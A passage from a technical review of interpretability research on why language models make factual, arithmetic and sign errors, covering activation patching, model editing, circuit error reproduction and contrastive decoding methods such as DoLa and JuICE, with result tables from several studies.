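| Gemma | 33 of 84 | 74 of 126 | 33 of 61 | 64 of 175 |
| Mistral | 62 of 185 | 92 of 147 | 69 of 91 | 86 of 114 |
| Phi-4 | 6 of 173 | 2 of 176 | 4 of 108 | 0 of 130 |
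| Llama | 42 of 121 | 131 of 138 | 21 of 26 | 24 of 24 |
| Qwen | 11 of 39 | 66 of 159 | 13 of 35 | 0 of 50 |

The intervention changed 95% of Llama's correct minus signs on determinants but none of its 72 correct plus signs. The direction therefore represents "minus" and not "error", as expected, since the researchers built it without using any errors. The intervention did change 29 of Llama's 68 wrong plus signs, because the formula reverses a layer's push toward either sign. Correct plus signs seem to have had stronger support than wrong ones.

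These figures allow a further test of the competition account. If a stamp outweighs a mechanism that has worked out the right sign, reversing the stamp should produce a plus mostly where plus is right, and so change wrong minus signs more often than right ones. On determinants, the opposite happened. Reversing the stamp changed 35% of wrong minus signs and 95% of right ones in Llama, and 28% and 42% in Qwen. On integration by parts, Qwen fits the prediction, with 37% of wrong minus signs changed and no right ones. This is the study's best evidence of an outweighed answer, although the right signs may just have had larger leads. Gemma and Mistral are harder to judge because their totals include errors where the written sign wasn't leading on replay and so couldn't count as changed.

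Phi-4 barely responded to the intervention, and its large leads are only part of the reason. The two layers it targeted supplied 19% of the MLP layers' total support for the written sign on determinants. Removing the 15 layers with the most credit lowered the wrong sign's lead by only 1.34 logits. On held-out cases, removing five layers chosen by attribution lowered it by 0.19, while removing five random layers lowered it by 2.70 on average. Attribution therefore hadn't identified the layers that Phi-4's errors depend on. Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless call Phi-4 the best-localised model, because they measure localisation by the share of errors whose lead peaks late.

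### Copying activations from correct runs

Agarwal and colleagues also took average activations from correct runs of Llama and Qwen and copied them into late layers during runs that gave wrong answers. In Qwen, this corrected at most 3 of 99 errors. In Llama, copying into one layer corrected 27 of 189 errors, but only 8 when the averages came from correct runs with the same written sign as the error. The researchers conclude that the stamp layers contain nothing specific to errors.

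The test was almost certain to give this result, because an average over many problems doesn't carry information about which sign this problem needs. Matching runs by the sign the model wrote makes this worse, because a correct run with a minus then supplies a minus to a problem that needs a plus. Copying activations from earlier layers between closely matched problems would give more evidence about where the error began.

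Copying average activations from errors into correct cases also changed little. It made none of 130 correct determinant signs wrong in Llama, and none of 141 in Qwen, where the activations were copied into the stamps. The Qwen result agrees with the attribution results, in which layer 75 pushed toward minus by 1.74 logits when minus was wrong and 1.72 when it was right.

### False facts from the ordinary recall route

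Factual errors can also come from the components that produce right answers. A model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago may say he was born there. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 12,293 factual questions. The researchers then blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the output changed. In Llama, 1,406 wrong answers depended on the name more than the average right answer did, and the researchers attributed these errors to false associations. The other 7,381 wrong answers depended on it less.

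The researchers defined association errors by the effect of blocking attention, so blocking it was bound to matter for them. But these errors also resembled right answers when the researchers corrupted activations at the name or the last token, which is independent evidence that both use the same recall route. Training the model to decline instead of giving a wrong answer worked for 82% of the other errors but only 33% of the association errors, apparently because the activations for association errors overlapped with those for true answers.

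This supports the diagnosis of a misapplied mechanism but doesn't rule out competition, because Cheang and colleagues didn't measure whether some components promoted "Honolulu" when the model answered "Chicago".

Mechanisms can also compete within a shared circuit. Sandoval argues that right and wrong answers share a circuit when a model compares 9.8 with 9.11. In that comparison, one neuron in layer 25 was five times as active for the right answer, and another was four times as active for the wrong one. If those neurons promote different answers, they could compete inside a circuit that looks the same for both answers at the level of layers and heads.

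### Locating a decision and changing it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, had already questioned whether finding where a model stores something tells you where to change it. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and located each one by causal tracing, which is activation patching with noise added to the subject's name in the failing run. They then replaced each fact with a false one using ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP layer.

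The strength of the tracing effect at a layer did little to predict whether an edit there would succeed, though it should have if editing worked best where the fact was stored. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Across other editing methods and goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

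Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer they tested except the last, so the edit's success hardly depended on where the fact had been stored. In Phi-4, by contrast, interventions at the layers credited with writing the sign almost always failed. Neither the success nor the failure of an edit proves whether a layer held the original answer or helped write it.

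The choice of edit can also make a location look special. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied 16 of the 1,024 heads in a 7-billion-parameter model, selected because probes on them best separated true from false answers. Adding a simple vector to these heads made the model more truthful than adding one to random heads. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set, random heads often did just as well. They also tried editing 24 heads one at a time, and for five of them the edit was as effective as fine-tuning the whole model. A trained edit can supply the desired behaviour itself, so its success is poor evidence that the edited location controls the competition between mechanisms.

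Some researchers still expect edits to work better when they target the right layers. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) proposes that edits should be more robust in layers that look up a fact than in later layers that extract it. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) fine-tuned models on an agent's failures, changing only layers it had located. In Qwen, this nearly matched ordinary fine-tuning while training 3.3 million parameters instead of 15 million. Results across model families were mixed, and the paper calls localised editing "neither miracle nor mirage". Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact, so *LACUNA* (2026) provides a test in which researchers choose where the information will be stored before the model learns it.

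Testing a weak version of an intervention may predict its effect better than knowing where the model represents the answer. In *Predictive Memory Localization*, Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast whether steering would shift a model's preference between two answers. In Qwen3-1.7B, information about where and how the model represented the answer raised the accuracy score from 0.66 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. Adding the model's response to weak steering raised it to 0.80. Results were similar in two other models, with 2 and 3 billion parameters. These scores apply to predicting shifts in probability. When the models generated free text, steering did not reliably turn wrong answers into right ones.

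## Whether the comparison itself produces two sides

Almost every result so far comes from comparing two answers, usually the correct token and one rival. A sceptic can object that this way of measuring would show two opposing sides in any model, whatever mechanisms it contained. The objection has three premises:

1. A logit difference has room for only two answers, so whatever counts against one counts for the other.
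2. The difference is a sum, so every component that affects it falls on one side or the other.
3. Researchers choose inputs because their outcomes differ, and the contributions add up to the outcome, so some contributions must differ too.

Two camps will therefore appear whether or not the model contains two mechanisms.

When a score compares "Warsaw" with "London", a component that lowers "Warsaw" and one that raises "London" get the same negative score. In their study of sign errors, Agarwal and colleagues call a negative contribution "an active vote for the opposite sign", because plus and minus are the only options. But a layer that only weakened the leading sign would get the same score. Dotsinski and colleagues also report clear competition in Llama 3.1 8B, although they could not isolate the heads responsible.

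The argument shows that a two-sided table is not evidence of two mechanisms, but it does not show that there is only one.

### Six components and one noisy process

Suppose six components contribute the following amounts to the correct answer's lead.

| Component | Contribution | Total without it |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1.1 | −1.3 |
| B | +0.6 | −0.8 |
| C | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| D | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| E | −0.7 | +0.5 |
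| F | −1.0 | +0.8 |

The contributions add up to −0.2, so the model gives the wrong answer. A, B and C look like a mechanism for the right answer, and D, E and F look like a slightly stronger mechanism for the wrong one. If later layers don't compensate, removing any one of D, E and F corrects the answer, so the competition account also seems to pass the test for control.

Now suppose there is no rival and all six components do the same job. Each adds 0.3 to the correct answer's lead on average, with independent random variation (a standard deviation of 0.8). The total averages 1.8, and the model is right on about 82% of inputs. It errs when the variation pulls the total below zero. If the total is −0.2, each component has about a 48% chance of being positive, so a typical error of this size has about three positive components and three negative ones. One noisy process can therefore easily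 produce the table above.

Sorting inputs by outcome makes the pattern look more convincing. In this process, each of the six components contributes +0.40 on average when the model is right and −0.18 when it is wrong. All six seem to switch from supporting the right answer to opposing it, although none has a special role in errors.

New inputs can distinguish noise from real camps. In the noisy process, F would support the right answer on about 65% of new inputs, and F and A would each oppose it in about 59% of new errors. If F belonged to a rival mechanism, it would keep opposing the right answer in new errors while A kept supporting it. Only a stable split like this would suggest real camps, and even that isn't proof, because a layer that always favours "8" will look like a stable opponent as long as the right answer is never 8.

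### Opposition that depends on the choice of direction

The model's architecture determines what counts as a head or a layer, but researchers have more freedom in choosing directions in the residual stream. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that this freedom can create the appearance of an opposing mechanism.

Let Δ be the change in the stream between two runs, and let *w* be the direction in which the logit difference rises fastest. To a first approximation, copying the whole state from one run to the other changes the logit difference by *w* · Δ. Copying only the part along a direction *d* of length 1 changes it by

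effect of *d* = (*w* · *d*)(*d* · Δ)

If a researcher splits the state into components along perpendicular directions, the effects of the components add up to the effect of the whole state. One component can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the others have a combined effect in the opposite direction.

In Tanyel and Ayvaz's two-dimensional example, Δ is (1, 0) and *w* is (1, 1), so the total effect is 1. Along the two original axes, the effects are 1 and 0, so neither opposes the other. But if the researcher chooses the direction halfway between Δ and *w*, the effect along it is 1.207 and the effect along the perpendicular direction is −0.207. Tanyel and Ayvaz say that this negative contribution is "not a separate mechanism". The halfway direction moves the state along the second axis, where the two runs don't differ, and the perpendicular direction only reverses that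 movement.

Unless Δ and *w* are parallel, a single pair of runs always has one direction with a positive effect and another with a negative effect. When Qwen2.5-0.5B judged film reviews, the estimated effects of individual directions just before the output ranged from −2.38 to 3.40 times the effect of switching the whole input.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), a popular method for finding such directions, trains a direction so that copying along it produces the desired answer. With its usual training objective, DAS found a direction with 3.0 times the effect of the whole input. Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of this excess across fourteen models of up to 32 billion parameters by training DAS to match the whole input's effect instead of rewarding ever larger effects.

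### Right answers by an unused route

Changing the model and observing the result may not avoid the objection either, because an intervention can produce the right output through a mechanism that the model does not normally use.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network of three hidden units. The first and third copy the input, while the second stays at zero. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the first has no effect. Yet copying activations from another run along an equal mix of the first and second units makes the network output that run's value, because the difference in the first unit between the two runs now changes the second.

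Makelov et al. (2023) found a similar case in GPT-2 small, in sentences where the model must choose between two names. Copying along a learned direction in one MLP layer reduced the correct name's lead by 46.7%, while copying the layer's whole activation increased it by 8%. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They showed that the same test would also classify the third unit of the small network as an illusion, although that unit does carry the signal. They also considered the GPT-2 evidence weak because the learned direction changed the chosen name in only 4.2% of cases.

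*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) showed that common interventions often put a model into states that ordinary inputs don't produce. These states can be harmless, or they can activate hidden pathways, and the paper did not settle how to tell which has happened.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) made the question testable by planting hidden pathways in four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The models chose between singular and plural verbs or between "he" and "she". Each pathway reads one direction of an MLP layer's input and switches on only above a threshold that none of the test prompts reaches. The models therefore answer those prompts as before, but an intervention can push the input past it. If an intervention succeeds but the answer reverts when the researchers switch the pathways off, the intervention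 worked through the wrong mechanism.

The pathways came in four kinds:

- new units that are silent on ordinary prompts
- extra input to one existing neuron
- extra input spread over 64 existing neurons
- extra input spread over 128 existing neurons, with each neuron kept within its normal range so that only their combination is unusual

Across about 1.4 million interventions, an unusual state in the stream was not a reliable sign that an intervention had used a hidden pathway. On the pronoun task, distance from the nearest ordinary state identified wrong-mechanism successes with scores of only 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is chance. These successes were usually closer to an ordinary state than the genuine ones were.

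The detector that Liu and Chen propose, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), looks at later layers instead. It records each MLP neuron's range on ordinary prompts with the same answer, then repeats the intervention with every later neuron confined to its range:

HPC = (lead − lead with neurons confined) / typical lead on ordinary prompts

Negative values count as zero. A high value means the answer depended on abnormal activity. HPC scored 0.82 to 1.00 on pathways that push individual neurons out of their normal range. When every neuron stayed within its range, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A variant that first moves each layer's activity toward combinations seen on similar ordinary prompts scored 0.73 to 0.85 on most of these cases, but only 0.48 on pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B. The detector confines only MLP neurons at the final token, so it also doesn't cover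 pathways that run through attention or other positions.

Learned directions tended to work through the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes relied mostly on these pathways, not counting those that keep neurons within range. On the verb task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. Directions learned before the pathways were planted also triggered them when the researchers made the change up to four times as large. In the Pythia models, this triggering accounted for 39% to 63% of successes on the pronoun task. Several interventions in earlier sections also worked only at unnatural strengths.

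Penalizing unusual activity in GPT-2's later layers cut the share of DAS successes that relied on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%. But when the researchers barred DAS from the directions that normally carry the signal, at least 92% of its remaining successes on pronouns still used the planted pathways.

In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes depended on neurons outside their normal range, whether the researchers copied whole activations or used unrestricted DAS. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of DAS's successes on verbs showed such dependence when it had to avoid its usual direction and the few main directions of variation. However, the same threshold caught at most 2.6% of wrong-mechanism successes through planted pathways that kept neurons within range, so the low rate is almost no evidence about that kind of pathway.

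### Tests that noise should fail

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found that a standard analysis linked parts of its brain to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns of similar false discoveries in neural networks, since probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a randomised network for comparison. This is a hard test for competition accounts to pass, because a random transformer's logits are also sums, and their terms will also divide into two opposing groups.

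Researchers can also compare the proposed rival with randomly chosen components of the trained model, but they need new inputs to do this. On the input in the table, removing F will always look better than removing a random component, because F was chosen for its negative contribution there. The layers said to cause Phi-4's sign errors failed this kind of comparison.

Scoring more than two answers can show whether F raises the wrong answer or lowers the right one, which a logit difference hides. Suppose the correct count of apples is 10, the model answers 14, and F contributes −1.0 to the lead of "10" over "14". If F raises "14" alone, it promotes the error. If it lowers "10" alone, it helps "8" and "11" as much as "14", and something else must explain why the model chose 14. Rai and colleagues could check this kind of difference because they used four parenthesis tokens.

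A stronger reply is to manipulate each side separately. Wang did this in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026), using three Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt gave four labelled pairs of numbers, such as "3,5,A" and "1,2,B", and the model had to infer the rule and label a fifth pair. Wang used one set of prompts to sort attention heads into "writers", which support the correct label, and "cancellers", which oppose it. Wang then removed each group on 500 new prompts.

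In all six combinations of model and task, removing the writers reduced the correct label's lead by 0.25 to 0.99, and removing the cancellers increased it by 0.13 to 0.29. In one case, the separate effects were −0.25 and +0.29, and removing both groups together barely changed the lead. Removing the cancellers also raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points.

The single noisy process would fail this test. Each of its components helps on average, so removing the ones that opposed the right answer earlier would make new answers worse. The cancellers also can't just be damping whichever label is ahead, because shrinking a lead doesn't change which label wins. This is good evidence for stable opposition within a task, though the models were not good at the task. In one case, accuracy rose from 54.6% to 61.4% on a choice between two labels.

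The roles did not always carry over to other tasks. One group of cancellers supported correct answers when the task was to give antonyms. "Canceller" therefore describes a head's role in a particular task rather than a type of head.

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, found much less stable groups of helping and interfering heads in Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each head a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that scales its output, and adjusted all the gates together to make the correct text more probable. A head counted as interfering if its gate stayed low even when the optimization also favored higher values. Over ten random seeds, 84% of heads helped or interfered at least once, but for any model and task at most 1.3% interfered every time. The difference from Wang's results may be partly due to the method, since Wang tested each head separately,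 while here a head's role depends on which other heads remain active.

*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) gives another reason not to infer a head's general role from one prompt. For eight heads or groups of heads, restoring each one's contribution while the model processed a prompt recovered the model's behaviour on that prompt. Copying the contribution into a different prompt failed in all eight cases, because it either had no useful effect or had an effect similar to that of the control copies.

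### Whether circuits reproduce errors

The most demanding reply to the objection is to predict errors that were not used to find the mechanisms. Researchers often explain how a model does a task by proposing a circuit, a subset of its components and connections. They test the circuit by replacing all activations outside it, for example with average values, and checking whether the model still performs well. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits also reproduce the model's mistakes. They measured error agreement, the share of the model's errors on which the circuit gives the same wrong answer.

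The main test was indirect object identification, in which the model must choose which of two names receives something. After "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the right answer is "Sara". GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 such prompts. A circuit that always chose the right name would therefore match the model on 99.1% of them but explain none of its errors.

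The circuits they tested came close to this. One was a well-known circuit of 26 heads that researchers had worked out by hand, and automated searches had found the others. With averages in place of the parts of the model outside each circuit, the circuits matched 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct choices but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. The automated searches had tried to match the model's full output, including its mistakes, so a bias toward correct answers in their objective can't explain the gap.

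Errors might be harder to reproduce simply because they are close calls, which a small disturbance can reverse. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct choices that had similar margins. The hand-made circuit still matched 94.9% of these correct choices but only 14.8% of the errors. On multiple-choice science questions, small margins explained much more of the gap. One circuit for Llama-3.1-8B matched 80.0% of all correct choices and 54.9% of the errors, but only 46.7% of the correct choices with margins similar to the errors'.

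A circuit can reproduce a model's errors well even when a task has many possible answers. In a task with 14 candidate names for a function's next argument, one automatically found circuit matched 69.4% of a small model's errors and 65.6% of its correct choices. The hand-made circuit for the same task matched 35.8% of the errors and 77.1% of the correct choices.

Zhang and colleagues then searched for what the hand-made circuit for GPT-2 had left out by restoring omitted heads at particular token positions. They favoured additions that reproduced more errors without losing many correct choices, and the final extension had 63 of them. On 26,000 new prompts containing 225 errors, the extension raised the circuit's agreement with GPT-2 on these errors from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct choices fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%.

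Two controls make it unlikely that this came from adding more heads or from a general push toward the wrong name. Random extensions of the same structure reached between 17.3% and 41.3%. Adding a constant to the logit of the repeated name reached 20.4% with the same loss of correct choices.

### Two routes to the wrong name

The original circuit contains "name mover" heads, which copy a name to the output, and inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name. The extended circuit reproduced 137 more errors than the original, and Zhang and colleagues identified two ways the restored heads produced these errors.

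One route begins at the object, such as "bone". Restored heads carry information from that word into the stream, changing what the inhibition heads read at the second "Courtney". The altered signal makes the name movers attend more to "Courtney" and copy it. Inserting only this signal into the original circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 errors. Giving the restored heads information from a prompt with "snack" in place of the object corrected 107 errors. Holding the inhibition heads' outputs fixed undid 68 of those corrections, so much of the object's influence passes through these heads.

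The other route begins at the correct name. Five restored heads in the first layer change how the model represents that name, so the name movers retrieve it less and the copy-suppressing heads L10H7 and L11H10, called "negative name movers", retrieve it more. Inserting this change alone reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. Either change alone must therefore reproduce at least 18 of the errors.

These results count against the simplest explanation of the errors as competition. The hand-made circuit missed most of the errors even though it already had two opposing sides, since it includes the negative name movers. In the inhibition route, the heads that normally copy the right name copy the wrong one because their input has changed. The route through the correct name shifts the balance between supporting and opposing heads, but the change begins in the first layer, far from where those heads act.

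Zhang and colleagues call error reproduction a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit. A circuit that answers correctly where the model errs has left out something that caused the error, but a circuit that gives the same wrong answer can do so for a different reason. In the task with two names, only one wrong answer is possible, so whenever the circuit and the model both err, their answers match. On science questions, fitting a fixed bias for each answer letter raised one circuit's error agreement from 38.5% to 62.8% without changing anything inside the circuit.

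Researchers could test a competition account the same way. They would keep only the two proposed mechanisms, replace the rest of the model's activations with averages, and check whether the reduced model gives the same wrong answers as the full model on new inputs. The studies in earlier sections mostly tested instead whether an intervention corrected errors.

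## Correcting errors by changing the balance at run time

If an error occurs because a rival outweighed the right answer, changing the balance while the model runs should correct it. Trying this is both an attempted repair and a test of control, the fourth premise of a competition account. RASteer, the scaling of one or two attention weights, and the reversed push toward a minus sign all tried this by acting on chosen components. Other methods leave the network unchanged and alter only how tokens are scored during decoding, the step that picks each token.

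### Subtracting a run without the context

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding for models that ignore a document in favour of what they have memorised. For each new token the model runs twice, once with the document and once with only the question, and every candidate gets a new score:

new score = (1 + a) × logit with context − a × logit without context

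With *a* = 0.5 and invented logits, the order of two answers reverses:

| Answer | Logit with context | Logit without context | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the document | 5.0 | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| Memorised | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.25 |

The formula adds *a* times the change the document made. Here the document raised its own answer by 4.0 and lowered the memorised one by 0.5, a shift of 4.5 in its favour. The memorised answer led by 0.5, so any *a* above about 0.11 would have put the document's answer ahead.

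In early results, the method raised LLaMA-30B's accuracy from 9.6% to 37.7% on NQ-Swap, which replaces the answer in each document with a random alternative. On Memo-Trap, accuracy rose from 25.8% to 50.6%. FLAN-T5, a model trained to follow instructions, lost a little accuracy on the original, unswapped documents.

This is a weak test of control because the method changes the balance between two complete runs, not between two mechanisms. A success shows that the document moved the model toward the right answer, but not far enough. That could happen because recall outweighed copying, or because a single mechanism gave the document too little weight.

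The method can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Suppose the right answer scores 6.0 in both runs, and another word scores 5.5 with the document and 3.0 without it. The method changes these scores to 6.0 and 6.75, so it picks a word that neither run would have chosen. Tao and Agrawal (2026) give a real example in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*. When asked who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, a model answered "Michael Gambon" both with and without a passage that named him. Context-aware decoding changed the answer to "Richard Harris".

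Tao and Agrawal compared the method with ordinary decoding on ten sets of questions, using Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Ministral-3-8B. When they scored answers by exact wording, the method often seemed to help. When GPT-4o-mini judged the meaning instead, the method beat ordinary decoding only on NQ-Swap, by about 2 to 6 points, and did worse on the other nine sets in all three models. When the passages mentioned a misleading date or name, it cut the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 58% to 30%.

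Later versions adjust *a* at each token. AdaCAD sets it from the disagreement between the two runs, and under the same judge it did about as well as ordinary decoding or somewhat better. Tao and Agrawal's own method rarely subtracts. It uses the run without context when the two runs agree and that run is confident. Otherwise, it uses the run with context if that one is confident, and it subtracts only if neither condition holds. Such cases made up 1% to 2% of tokens, and removing the subtraction altogether hardly changed the results on a small subset. Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing one run for each token rather than from reweighting the two.

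### Subtracting an earlier layer

DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", needs only one run. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, read an early layer with the logit lens and scored each token by how much its probability had grown since then:

score = ln(final probability / early-layer probability)

The DoLa paper gives the example of a question whose answer is Olympia, the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" is about equally probable across layers, while "Olympia" becomes more probable in the later ones. Suppose "Seattle" goes from 0.35 to 0.40 and "Olympia" from 0.05 to 0.30. Each token's score is the natural log of its final probability divided by its early one, which gives 0.13 for "Seattle" and 1.79 for "Olympia", so "Olympia" ranks higher. At each token, DoLa picks the early layer whose predictions differ most from the final ones. It also excludes any token whose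 final probability is less than a tenth of the top token's, because a very improbable token can become many times more probable and still be a bad answer.

DoLa subtracts an early layer's predictions from the final layer's because it assumes that facts emerge in the later layers. This assumption fits the sentence pairs for which Deng found that middle layers favour the wrong answer and later layers correct it. But if Datta and colleagues are right that late layers suppress correct letter counts, the subtraction would strengthen that suppression.

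On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, DoLa raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative by 12 to 17 points in four LLaMA models. It has done less for newer ones. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *PruneCD*, compared it with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Test | Greedy | DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 67.0% | 67.3% |
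| Natural Questions (search queries) | 37.0% | 37.3% |
| StrategyQA (several facts combined) | 75.4% | 73.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 77.2% | 78.2% |

On TruthfulQA, the combined score for truthfulness and informativeness still rose, from 37% to 53%. The gain came from more informative answers, while the share of truthful answers fell from 89% to 79%. If the method worked by releasing suppressed facts, that share should have risen.

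Yu, Lee and colleagues trace the small effect to the early layers. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread, and the early-layer predictions had an average entropy of 11.75, close to the 11.76 of a perfectly even spread over the model's roughly 128,000 tokens. Subtracting these predictions therefore lowers every token's score by nearly the same amount and leaves the tokens' order almost unchanged. Their alternative subtracts the predictions of a copy of the model that skips several layers. It raised the GSM8K score to 81.4% but the TriviaQA score only to 67.5%.

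DoLa now serves mainly as a baseline. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses attention patterns to choose the layer, and reports gains in factuality at least as large as DoLa's.

### Heads that change sides

Reweighting attention heads is a more direct test because it acts on the mechanisms proposed to compete. PH3 (Jin et al., 2024) uses patching to label some heads "memory" and others "context". It then removes context heads to make the model rely on memory, or memory heads to make it rely on the prompt.

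This works only if a head keeps its role. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested that in Gemma-2B with two kinds of false context. In a substitution conflict, one false sentence precedes the question, such as a claim that the capital of France is Beijing. In a coherent conflict, a whole paragraph elaborates on the falsehood. They selected the four heads whose removal most changed the probability of the false answer under substitution, then removed the same heads under coherent conflict:

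| Head | Change in the false answer's probability, substitution | Change, coherent conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Li, Chen and Tong classify all four heads as context heads and say that two of them became memory heads under coherent conflict. The labels are confusing, because if removing a head makes the false answer more likely, that head must have been suppressing it. Whichever label is right, two of the four heads reversed their effect.

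Combining useful interventions can also fail. Li, Chen and Tong ranked heads by how much removing each one alone raised the probability of the memorised answer under coherent conflict. That probability was 0.03 in the intact model, 0.12 without the top head and 0.24 without the top three, but only 0.14 without the top ten. Effects measured one head at a time may not add up, because removing several heads at once changes the input to the later ones, and so the output they would have produced.

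Some of the effects of removing a single component may come from general damage to the model. Under coherent conflict, removing the attention or MLP output of nearly any layer raised the probability of the memorised answer. That probability started close to zero, so it had little room to fall, and anything that made the false answer less likely could raise it.

### Running the model twice

Li, Chen and Tong designed JuICE ("Just Run Twice") to deal with both problems. The first four steps choose the heads, and the last two apply to every new prompt:

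1. Take four example questions, each with no conflict, a substitution conflict and a coherent conflict.
2. Strengthen and weaken each head in turn by several amounts, and record how much the probability of the desired answer changes under each kind of conflict.
3. Discard any head that makes the desired answer less likely under any of the three conditions. Do this separately for strengthening and weakening, which gives two lists.
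4. Keep the five or ten heads with the highest total on each list.
5. Run the new prompt normally and save the outputs of the chosen heads.
6. Run it again, adding a multiple of each saved output to what the head now writes. The multiple is positive for one list and negative for the other, and a validation set determines its size.

The saved outputs matter when a head changes its behaviour. Suppose a late head adds 1.0 to "London" in the first run, but would add 0.8 to "Warsaw" once an earlier head has been weakened. Removing the late head loses its support for "Warsaw", while subtracting its saved output keeps that support and lowers "London" by 1.0.

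The next table gives average accuracy over six kinds of fact, such as capitals, book authors and company founders. Only the true answer counts as correct.

| Model and method | No conflict | Substitution | Coherent conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, unchanged | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| with an instruction to use memory | 78.1% | 29.6% | 10.5% |
| with PH3 | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| with JuICE's heads, one run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
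| with JuICE | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, unchanged | 78.7% | 11.0% | 0.4% |
| with an instruction to use memory | 78.7% | 70.1% | 3.7% |
| with PH3 | 80.7% | 78.1% | 39.2% |
| with JuICE's heads, one run | 80.2% | 77.4% | 73.7% |
| with JuICE | 84.5% | 84.2% | 84.7% |

This is some of the better evidence that a false statement can outweigh a memorised fact. Li, Chen and Tong chose the heads using only examples about capital cities, yet the same heads also restored the names of authors and founders, which those examples could not have supplied. Accuracy was also nearly as high when a false statement contradicted the fact as when none did, as expected if the facts had been available all along.

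But JuICE also helped when the prompt contained no false statement, raising Llama-3-8B's accuracy on book authors from 55.6% to 86.5%. Nothing in those prompts competed with the author's name, so the heads must also affect something else, perhaps whether the model gives a name at all. The multiples could also reach −3, which is enough to reverse a head's contribution.

When shifting the balance toward the prompt instead, JuICE had the best average over five tests in all six models, but context-aware decoding beat it on NQ-Swap in three of the models.

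JuICE's second run roughly doubles the computation for each prediction, and the saved outputs take up memory. Li, Chen and Tong expect only a slight effect on speed but say the method may not suit applications where efficiency matters most. Context-aware decoding also needs two runs.

### Missed medical emergencies

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) report a much less successful attempt in *Interpretability without actionability*. They asked two models whether each of 400 patient messages and notes required anyone to act. Of these, 144 described a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct identified 65 of the hazards (45%). A linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with a score of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance.

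The researchers tried four ways of turning this apparent knowledge into better answers. The first used Steerling-8B, a model that passes information through 33,732 labelled medical concepts, which a user can switch on or off. The other three used Qwen. One set 20 sparse autoencoder features to their average values for hazards the model caught. The last two, which Basu and colleagues call activation patching and truthfulness steering, are nearly the same method. Both add a vector at layers 22 and 23 that points from the average missed hazard to the average caught one.

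| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: layer 22 vector, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: layer 23 vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: random vector, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
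| Qwen: random vector, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |
| Qwen: layer 23 vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

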